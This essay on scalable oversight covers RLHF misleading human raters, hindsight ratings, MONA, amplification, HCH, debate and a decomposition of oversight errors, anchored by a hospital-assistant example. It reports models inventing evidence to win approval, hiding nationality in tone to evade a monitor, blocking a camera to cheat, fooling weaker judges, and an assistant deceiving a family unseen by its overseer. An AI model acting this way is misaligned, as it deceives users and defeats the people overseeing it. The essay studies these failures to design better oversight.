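In the experiments on overoptimisation, the small reward model made errors, but the judge it was trained to predict was right by definition. Human judges can be wrong, and training may find answers that fool them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in question answering and programming. Their models either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer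 or ten to judge a program.

After the models were trained on a reward model or an automatic stand-in for human ratings, people approved of their work more often, but it was hardly more often correct. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points in answering questions about stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points in programming. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. With one of the reward models, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about the stories, up from 41.0% before training. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tended to use.

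Other researchers often cited this as a natural example of training that teaches deception. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the model being trained saw an extract too short for it to find the correct answer.

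Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the question-answering experiments with a newer model that could read the whole story, and also gave the story to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. They did not repeat the human study, and they looked at the programming task only briefly.

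The LessWrong version of the critique includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that cut-off texts are common in practice and that real raters can't check long articles either. The point about raters is fair, but it means the researchers studied what happens when nobody in the process can check the facts. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. The hospital should therefore worry more about patients' quick ratings of the assistant than about ratings from people who have the medical notes in front of them.

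### Showing raters what happened next

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who needed an 8K television might be pleased when the chatbot said one of them was 8K, and learn only after buying it that the claim was false.

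Another language model played the customers and gave the ratings used in training. In ordinary training, it rated each conversation right after the conversation ended. In the alternative, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product it had bought met its needs. The chatbot could not raise these later ratings just by making customers expect too much, because the chatbot's claims about the product did not affect the simulated outcome.

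Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Ratings are out of 5. Utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
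| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence for describing the advisor as someone who knows how things turned out. Related work makes the same argument without testing this method. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) suggests collecting judgments over time, because a single rating can mislead when consequences come late. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings of single sessions reward agreement and reassurance even when a user would benefit from some discomfort.

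Hindsight would be harder to use in the diagnosis case. A buyer can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution, but a patient who kept her diagnosis secret sees only how secrecy turned out. A simulation could show her both outcomes, but her rating would then depend on how well the simulator predicts her daughter's behavior.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Judging results in hindsight can also reward a system for reaching them in a way nobody noticed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied plans in which no single step earns the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so training can teach a system to prepare a trick now and collect the reward later. MONA gives each step credit only for its own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next. The system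 can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor programs could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.

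In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them from the rewritten text. Nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision in the invented data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For two applicants with identical finances, it described the Welsh one's ratio of debt to income as very low and warned of the English one's extremely low margin. Its decisions were better than would have been possible without knowing nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without this information.

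The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera monitors it. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes. Heath examined the released data for this setting in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a 2026 follow-up. In that data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time.

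However, that MONA agent had a perfect overseer. Heath also tried overseers that had learned to estimate whether an action would lead to proper behaviour or cheating, which is closer to the two-part design. The best such run produced no cheating but only 11.9% proper behaviour. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely manages the task has few chances to cheat, so this pilot doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

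MONA does not stop a system from misleading its overseer within a single step, so it would not prevent flattery. Using it also means losing good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to losing the program AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. They intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer check, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

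Farquhar and colleagues also found that MONA fails if approval depends on results. When they let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval, the model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. They conclude that foresight is safer than the kind of hindsight Liang and colleagues use, at least for systems much more capable than people.

The two results are compatible because hindsight corrects a rater's mistaken expectations but not mistakes in how the outcome is scored. The shopping study scored outcomes by what the customer needed, whereas the scoring in the loan study rewarded discrimination. In the diagnosis case, "nobody complained" would be a dangerous outcome to show a rater, because an assistant could achieve it by hiding letters. Foresight seems better suited to long tasks like managing the patient's messages for a year, and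 hindsight to single pieces of advice whose results are easy to check.

### Searching for the advisor's blind spots

Yudkowsky doubted that a system trained to predict people would learn to predict them correctly. As Christiano describes the objection, such a system might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but use a slightly different definition of utility from theirs. It might then predict that people would approve of it killing its users, because this scored highest under its own definition. Christiano replied that this would be a bad prediction, since people obviously don't approve of being killed. He thought the question was how hard it would be for the system to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He granted that the error might seem so obvious to us partly because we are humans predicting humans.

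His reply is more convincing now for ordinary actions, because language models have learned what people approve of from an enormous amount of text. But Ryan Carey, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that predicting approval well for the actions people normally take may not be enough. A system that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval can choose one outside that range, like the assistant choosing among strange options.

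Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to the search itself. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he compares a child who comes to care about working hard at school with one who comes to care about his mother's evaluation of his plans. The second child has a reason to look for plans that she would overrate, and he gets better at finding them as he gets smarter. Turner concludes that developers shouldn't build a system that searches for its grader's mistakes and then hope to make the grader strong enough. The two-part design has the structure he objects to, because the assistant looks for the action with the highest predicted rating.

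One reply is that the grader only has to be better at catching bad proposals than the search is at finding ones that fool it, which developers could try to ensure by giving the overseer AI assistants. Christiano also suggested applying approval to Arthur's internal steps. Hugh would disapprove of a step like "look for proposals that would fool Hugh", so Arthur wouldn't take it. Critics answered that this may only move Hugh's mistakes to a lower level, and that he would have to understand Arthur's reasoning well enough to rate it.

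Developers could also limit the search. A system using quantilization, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor, picks at random from, for example, the top-rated tenth of actions a person might take. If people would take some disastrous action once in a million cases, the system would take it at most once in 100,000, even if the predictor rated it highest. The system would also miss many excellent actions, and the guarantee would depend on a good model of what people normally do.

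## Building the advisor through amplification and debate

An approval-directed agent is only as good as its overseer, and the wisest overseers are hypothetical. Developers could instead define the advisor as a procedure and run as much of it as they can. For example, the advisor's answer could be what Hugh would say if he could pass parts of the question to assistants, who could pass on parts of theirs. This advisor is also idealised, but the hospital could start running the procedure now with Hugh and three assistants, and add more later.

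The two main procedures are amplification, which gives a person AI helpers for parts of a question, and debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

### Iterated amplification

Suppose Hugh has an hour to decide what the assistant should do about the secret diagnosis, and the family's messages would take him a month to read. He asks one copy of an AI model why the patient wants secrecy, another how her daughter has taken bad news before, and a third what the doctors expect. He reads their answers and decides. If Hugh and the copies judge better together than the model does alone, developers can train the model on the joint decision.

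Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Call the person H and the model X. The algorithm has five steps:

1. H receives a question, asks copies of X several sub-questions, reads the answers, and answers the original question.
2. Another model, H′, learns to predict H's part in this work, meaning which sub-questions he asks and how he combines the answers.
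3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions than H would have time for.
4. X learns to give those answers by itself, without asking any sub-questions.
5. The improved X replaces the copies that help H and H′, and the process continues.

X starts out answering at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns the easy answers he can give. Those answers then help H with slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. The helpers don't have to be efficient. X still has something to learn if ten copies working together do 10% better than one.

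If all goes well, X ends up answering roughly as a very large team of copies of H would, though it need not work the way the team would. The algorithm uses no separate set of correct answers, so the standard for a good answer depends only on how H splits questions and combines the results. In the two-part design, H's habits in doing this would therefore be part of the advisor type T.

### A person consulting copies of himself

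*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes the ideal that this process approximates. In it, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls the arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". He thinks it is the best way he knows to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but says it has plenty of problems.

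An HCH advisor avoids some of the difficulties with long reflection. If each copy of Hugh works for an hour at his desk, none has time to go mad, develop strange tastes or come to despise the original Hugh. But no copy ever thinks about the whole question for long. Supporters hope that many short pieces of thinking can replace one long one, though HCH's definition doesn't guarantee that they can.

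A reader of the essay objected that many different machines might fit the definition, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh asks the machine the question he was given and repeats its answer, a machine that answers "yes" fits, because Hugh would say "yes" if he had it, and so does one that answers "no". Developers can avoid this by limiting the number of levels, so that the copies of Hugh at the bottom have no machine and each level's answers depend only on the level below.

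### Learning by imitation or by approval

In the algorithm above, X learns to imitate H and his helpers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification, and combines it with inspections in which the person uses the model's help to examine the model as it changes.

Developers could instead let X propose an answer, have H and his helpers rate it, and train X to earn higher ratings. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to work this way. The reward model would estimate q_T, with T set to "Hugh, assisted by copies of the current model". This combines amplification with approval prediction, and the overseer improves as the model does.

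Suppose X drafts a letter for the patient to send her daughter, telling her the news. Hugh and his helpers might recognise that it is excellent, although they could never have written it. X can learn to write such letters under approval training, but under imitation it can only learn to write the ones they would produce. Approval training can also reward a letter that only seems excellent to them, so in Christiano's version the overseer uses other copies of the model to look for faults in a proposal before scoring it. Christiano suspects that systems trained for approval can become as capable as the underlying learning method allows, and that those trained to predict a person's answers probably can't. He also expects that if Hugh is more guarded, the system will be less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

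Christiano's 2014 proposal starts with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthens both together. He thought this would reach a good result if the weaker overseers approved of handing over to stronger ones and could recognise a genuine improvement. The second condition seems harder to meet. If the hospital offers Hugh two candidates to succeed him, one more careful and the other merely more fluent, he may not be able to tell which is the more careful one. His successor then chooses the next overseer, so a mistake carries forward. In the two-part design, each succession also changes T, so the humans should review each succession like any other change of advisor.

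Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to evaluation. Developers train a reward model on a task that people can judge, then use that model to train an assistant. The assistant helps people judge a harder task, and their assisted ratings train the next reward model. For example, the hospital could first train a model to summarise medical records, since a nurse can check the summaries against the originals. The summaries would then help Hugh rate how another model had handled a patient's messages for a year.

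### The 2018 experiments and later work

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small puzzles. In one, the model learned where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. To find its place after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after ten, and then where an item in that position would be after ten more. The other four involved adding up entries that match a pattern and finding the value of a variable, the distance between two points in a network, and the group a point belongs to.

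A hand-written program split the questions in place of H. The resulting models learned the puzzles almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting for each puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So learning to break up a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it directly. However, Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world questions.

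Later researchers tested some of the method's assumptions with language models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review several of these studies in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In some, non-experts used a model's help to try to match experts. In others, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to criticise. A 2025 study of four games found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, whatever the method.

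### Eighty-five answers

Suppose Hugh splits his question into four parts, each helper splits its part into four, and the next helpers do the same. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 questions. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of containing a new mistake and nobody checks the answers, the chance that the whole run has no mistakes is 0.99^85, or about 43%.

Checking can improve this a great deal, depending on who does it.

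| Arrangement | Errors per answer | Chance that all 85 are right |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1% | 43% |
| A check that catches and corrects nine errors in ten | 0.1% | 92% |
| Majority vote of three helpers with independent errors | 0.03% | 97% |
| Majority vote of three helpers whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 | 0.95% | 44% |

Correlated errors are realistic when the helpers are copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of copies of the same model when judging answers. On one benchmark, it was 0.66 to 0.71 for one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. Mixed panels did worse than they would have with independent errors. The benchmark was harder than a task with 1% errors, so the last row is only an illustration. But it suggests that Hugh would gain more from a different kind of check, such as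 looking up the original message, than from asking two more copies.

A mistake at the bottom of the tree also doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong. Hugh may reach the same verdict even if one helper misdates a letter, and he can spot a problem when the helpers' answers are inconsistent. In the 2018 experiments, the program returned a question mark when its sub-answers were inconsistent.

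Training can make mistakes more serious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes having many opportunities for error from contamination, in which a system keeps a wrong result and reuses it. The calculation covers only the opportunities. Amplification also risks contamination, because once X learns a wrong answer, the mistake carries over to every later answer that depends on it. If X wrongly learns that adult children usually prefer not to know about a parent's illness, splitting questions among helpers won't correct the mistake, because all the helpers are copies of X.

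Human review would help, but the amount needed is hard to predict from a system's accuracy. The same study cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

### What debate lets a weak judge verify

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and argue about them, and a human or weaker AI judge picks a winner. Developers train the systems to win. The method relies on true answers being easier to defend than false ones when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

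In the diagnosis case, one debater might cite the daughter's messages to argue that she would rather not know. The other might reply that the main message was about a neighbour's illness. The judge can then settle the point by reading that one message. In a tree of 85 questions, an opponent who knows where the mistake is can lead the judge from the top to the bottom in four steps, without her seeing the other 81 questions.

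Computer scientists have a precise version of this claim. A judge who can do only a modest amount of calculation can solve only fairly easy problems alone. If she watches a debate between perfect players with unlimited computing power, she can correctly decide any problem in a much larger class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript to reach the right answer.

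Real debaters have limited computing power, which allows a dishonest strategy known as obfuscated arguments. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it arose in experiments. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that it isn't prime. The dishonest one says it is, divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't show the judge which one without finding a factor, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

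### Debating with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, splits her argument into smaller claims. The other, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and they repeat the process on that claim. Alice earns more the further Bob's estimate is off, but only if she names the right direction.

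Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. If she does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, so Alice no longer benefits from hiding it.

But Bob can also defeat some true arguments by casting slight doubt on many of their parts. The proof that honesty wins therefore requires a condition called stability. Stability means that if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for a fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Reversing that majority requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong,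 so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion depends on 100 claims all being true, ρ is at least 100, because one error can overturn it.

Without stability, an honest Bob can still beat a false argument, so the method tends to err by rejecting true arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

The method may still be hard to use for training. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, or about 0.004, while the payoff in the last round can be as high as 1. Developers would need a very large number of debates to distinguish such a small advantage from noise. Bob's work also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. Four claims give a factor of 4,096 and ten give about a billion,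 so Alice has to split her argument into only a few claims at each step.

### Experiments with models and people

In the first experiments, debaters helped a limited judge classify images by revealing information about them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the later work. From 2022, researchers had debaters argue about long stories. Debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy, but later debates did help judges who couldn't read the story themselves, first with skilled human debaters and then with language models. Results were mixed when judges could see everything the debaters saw.

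Elasky and colleagues studied this harder situation in 2026, using programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer's defence, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the others, the judge tended to treat an objection as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so the hospital might not need long debates.

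Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a training method. One model solved mathematics problems and criticised solutions, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic received the rest. When they trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to fool the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

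In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so they had to limit critics to 150 words. They think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. A similar experiment by another group in 2026 raised accuracy, but its critics learned to win with false objections.

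People may benefit from debate more reliably than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

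| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person | A single AI arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The gain for people is substantial, but 58% accuracy on questions with two possible answers is still poor. When Carro and colleagues tested people on a related question that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In groups of similar AI judges, a lone judge who was right gave in more often than one who was wrong.

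*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had human and AI judges assess disputed COVID-19 claims after a debate. The AI judges, which were given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people, were correct on 78.5% of claims, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Skilled rhetoric can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The study included a manipulated debate only if it had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, though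 training a debater to win also selects for arguments that sway judges.

### What the overseer has to know

An overseer can give bad ratings even if it is more intelligent than the system it oversees. Suppose the hospital's assistant drafts a note telling the daughter that her mother is tired after a trip to Leeds. The assistant knows from the calendar that her mother cancelled the trip. Hugh hasn't read the calendar, and he rates the note highly for tact. Training on this rating teaches the assistant to deceive the daughter in ways that Hugh can't see.

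According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, preventing this requires the overseer's rating to be as good an estimate of an action's real value as the agent could make. If the agent can foresee where the ratings will be too high, it can raise its score without choosing better actions. Hugh therefore needs to know whatever the assistant knows that is relevant to the action, and to understand why it matters.

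Amplification helps because Hugh's helpers are copies of the assistant and can read the same calendar, but he has to ask about the trip and the copy has to answer honestly. Training may also have taught the assistant things that no copy can put into words, such as which vague phrases stop people from asking more questions. Debate gives the opposing system a reason to mention the cancelled trip without being asked, if the judge then checks the calendar.

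Hugh could look at the assistant's reasoning as well as its note. LessWrong's version of *Informed oversight* points out that this requires him to understand something about how the assistant thinks. Looking at the reasoning may also become harder, since several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

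### Splitting and arguing moral questions

A debate about a program can end with a fact that the judge can look up, but a moral debate may end with another moral question. If the debaters narrow the diagnosis case down to whether breaking a confidence is worse than letting a daughter miss her mother's last year, the judge can't settle that by checking the messages in the file. She can only say which seems worse to her.

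Splitting the question doesn't remove the moral judgments either. Christiano and colleagues discuss comparing two designs for a city's transport system. Helpers can estimate the costs and find out whom each design would serve badly, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the benefits and which risks to accept. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgments from H along with everything else. In the tree of 85 questions, a person or model has to combine answers at 21 points. A small bias could enter at each, and biases in the same direction don't cancel out as random mistakes do. If everyone gives the daughter's interests 10% too little weight at each of the three levels of combining, her interests get 0.9^3, or about 73%, of the weight they should have in the final answer.

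Some moral questions may be impossible to split among helpers without changing the answer. Suppose Hugh asks 365 helpers, one for each day of a year, whether the assistant may stay silent that day, given that it could still tell the daughter the next day. Each may reasonably say yes, even though the whole year of silence might be a betrayal. One fact can also change the importance of another. The patient's request for secrecy may count for less if she made it in a panic, and a helper who sees only the request can't know that.

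Hard cases may also be unstable in the sense that matters for prover-estimator debate. When the advisor's average rating favoured silence over urging by only 0.02, a small change in one estimate would have reversed the verdict. An honest debater could lose such a case even if she were right. This is another reason to ask the patient by default.

These problems are less serious when the procedure only estimates what some other advisor would approve. If T is the informed patient, Hugh's helpers can look for evidence of what she cares about, and debaters can quote what she has said. They are arguing about a fact, although one that is hard to establish, and the judge only has to decide how much secrecy would matter to the patient, not how much it matters. The judge still has to keep their own opinions out of the estimate.

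If T is the procedure itself, such as "whatever Hugh and his helpers conclude", its moral judgments become part of the standard. People who endorse it accept Hugh's way of splitting questions and the weights he uses to combine the answers. If moral questions turned out not to be splittable, the procedure would still produce ratings, and a system could still learn to predict them. But people would have little reason left to follow it, because they endorsed it mainly on the expectation that its verdicts would resemble those of a thoughtful person with a great deal of time.

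Developers could test for this in cases small enough for one person to think through in a week. They would compare her verdicts with those of a team whose members each spent an hour on one part. Agreement would be some evidence that splitting works in larger cases, and disagreement would at least show which kinds of question splitting handles badly. The experiments described above don't provide this evidence, because they used questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their results carry over to areas where no program can check the answer. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need methods like debate, because these tasks have no answer key to train on.

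A chain of amplified overseers could also go wrong without anyone in it noticing. Christiano told Daniel Filan in an interview that if a world with AI and a world without it reached different views of what is good, he wouldn't know which to trust. The hospital can guard against this by recording people's verdicts on difficult cases before the first round of amplification, and by showing each new overseer's verdicts to reviewers who took no part in the process.

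## Where errors enter and how far they can be told apart

When the hospital's assistant gives bad advice, the hospital needs to know what to repair. People may have chosen the wrong advisor, the raters may not judge as that advisor would, or the system may mispredict the raters. To separate these possibilities, we can compare four ratings of the same action:

- q*, the rating by the advisor that the humans would endorse on fuller consideration
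- q_T, the rating by the advisor type T that they actually chose
- s, the rating by the stand-in, meaning the person, text or procedure that supplied the training ratings
- e, the system's estimate.

The gap between what the system estimates and what the humans would want on fuller consideration is then a sum of three errors:

e − q* = (e − s) + (s − q_T) + (q_T − q*).

The bracketed terms are, from left to right, estimation error, specification error and endorsement error. Each can be positive or negative, so two large errors can cancel and leave a small total.

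The equation holds for every option. Picking the option with the highest estimate adds selection error, which is the amount by which that option's gap exceeds the average gap, whichever of the three errors inflated its estimate.

### What an expressivist can mean by q*

A realist would add the correct rating to the list as a fifth. An expressivist cannot appeal to such a rating, so she needs another way to explain why q* matters.

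A person choosing an advisor can try to predict which one she would endorse after a process of reflection she trusts, such as reading how fifty families fared and arguing with people who disagree with her. Which advisor she would endorse is a question of fact, although a hard one. The answer matters to her because she approves of the process, though she could later withdraw that approval too. Endorsement error is the difference between her present choice and the one she would make after that process.

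On this reading, q* may not be a single number. Suppose the patient could come out of her reflection endorsing either the panel or her informed self, depending on whom she happened to talk to. The panel rates the option of saying nothing at 0.50, and her informed self rates it at 0.85. If she chose her informed self, her endorsement error for that option is between 0 and 0.35, and no further evidence would narrow the range. q* may also differ between the hospital and the daughter, because they would start from different attitudes.

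### Four explanations of one verdict

Suppose the hospital chose the panel, which would rate urging the patient to tell her daughter at 0.80. If the system overrates saying nothing by 0.35, that option gets 0.85 and scores highest. The same would have happened if the hospital had chosen the patient's informed self and the system had predicted her perfectly. The table gives the four ratings of saying nothing under different explanations.

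| What happened | q* | q_T | s | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel chosen, and the system mispredicted the raters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Panel chosen, but the raters judged differently from it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Patient chosen, but people would prefer the panel on reflection | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Patient chosen, and people would still choose her on reflection | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

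The system tells the daughter nothing in every row, so its silence doesn't distinguish the rows, and its other scores may not either. If a system aiming at the panel made errors of −0.20 for telling the daughter, +0.35 for silence and −0.10 for urging, its scores would match the informed patient's exactly. If its errors equaled the difference between the two advisors in every case, no number of verdicts would distinguish it from an accurate model of the patient.

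Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Many combinations of wants and planning faults produce the same behaviour, so an observer who sees everything an agent does still can't tell from that alone what it wants and how well it plans. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't remove the ambiguity. Preferring simple explanations doesn't remove it either, and can still leave wrong answers that would lead to bad decisions. For example, the simplest explanation of the assistant's scores is probably that it follows the patient accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs some normative assumptions that cannot come from observation alone.

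The two-part design provides some of the information their observer lacks. The hospital wrote T down, so it doesn't have to infer the advisor from the verdicts, and it can ask the raters what they think. A follow-up, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), adds that someone who knows a person's behaviour and how she is irrational can deduce her preferences. The hospital could correct its raters' scores this way. If they overrate silence by 0.10 in cases where it can check, it could subtract 0.10 elsewhere, assuming the bias carries over.

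But calling something a bias is a normative judgment. If the patient rates silence higher on days when she is in pain, measurement can't show whether the pain distorts her judgment, so the description of T has to specify that.

To find the error, the hospital can work backwards, starting with the system's prediction. It can ask 25 raters, chosen the same way as the training raters, to judge the same case. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.04, so an average near 0.50 would leave little doubt that the system had mispredicted the ratings.

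If the raters also give about 0.85, the hospital could give a random half of them the full file and a day to think, which would bring them closer to the panel as described. If that half's average falls to 0.55 while the others stay at 0.85, hurry or ignorance accounts for at least 0.30 of the score. The remaining distance to the ideal panel is unknown, because nobody can give the raters everything in the panel's description.

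If better conditions change nothing, the hospital should show the people who chose T its verdict and reasons alongside the verdicts of rival advisors. Only this comparison helps show whether they endorse T. It should come last, because otherwise people who reject a verdict of 0.85 might drop a panel that would never have given that verdict.

### Direct prediction and amplification compared

Direct approval prediction and amplification both train a system to predict human judgments. Ought, a research organisation that worked on amplification, describes distillation on its project page *Predicting Slow Judgments* as training a fast system to predict increasingly amplified human judgments. In the early rounds, this is much like predicting what a person would say after long thought. The two methods differ mainly in who supplies the judgments and how often the process repeats.

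| Error | Method | Where it arises | Does it grow with capability? | Who could notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Direct prediction | People approve a description without foreseeing its verdicts | No, but a stronger system applies it to more decisions | People who live with the results, such as the daughter | Choose another T and collect ratings for it |
| Endorsement | Amplification | People approve a way of splitting questions without foreseeing its verdicts | Possibly, as later rounds reach questions nobody can check | Reviewers outside the chain who recorded verdicts beforehand | Change the people or their instructions and restart from an earlier round |
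| Specification | Direct prediction | Raters lack time or facts | Yes, once the system knows relevant things they don't | Raters with more time, or patients who learn the outcome | Use better-informed or later ratings |
| Specification | Amplification | Splitting loses something, or the helpers share a blind spot | Unclear, as helpers improve but may keep their shared errors | Someone who thinks the whole question through | Add a different kind of check, or split questions differently |
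| Estimation | Direct prediction | Ratings are few, or the case is unfamiliar | Usually shrinks | Developers with ratings kept out of training | Collect ratings of unfamiliar cases |
| Estimation | Amplification | The model learns the team's answers imperfectly | Shrinks within a round but can build up over rounds | Developers who rerun the team on a sample | Retrain before the next round |
| Selection | Direct prediction | The system compares many options | Yes, with the number of options | Developers who check the ratings of winning options | Limit the search or correct the estimates |
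| Selection | Amplification | Training rewards what the team approves, though imitation avoids most of this | Yes, under approval training | Helpers who look for faults in the winner | Use imitation, or stronger fault-finding |

The entries about capability are more expectations than findings. Amplification's main advantage is in the specification rows, because Hugh and his helpers can know much more than Hugh alone. The drawback is that a mistake may be several levels down, as in the tree of 85 answers, where fewer people would see it.

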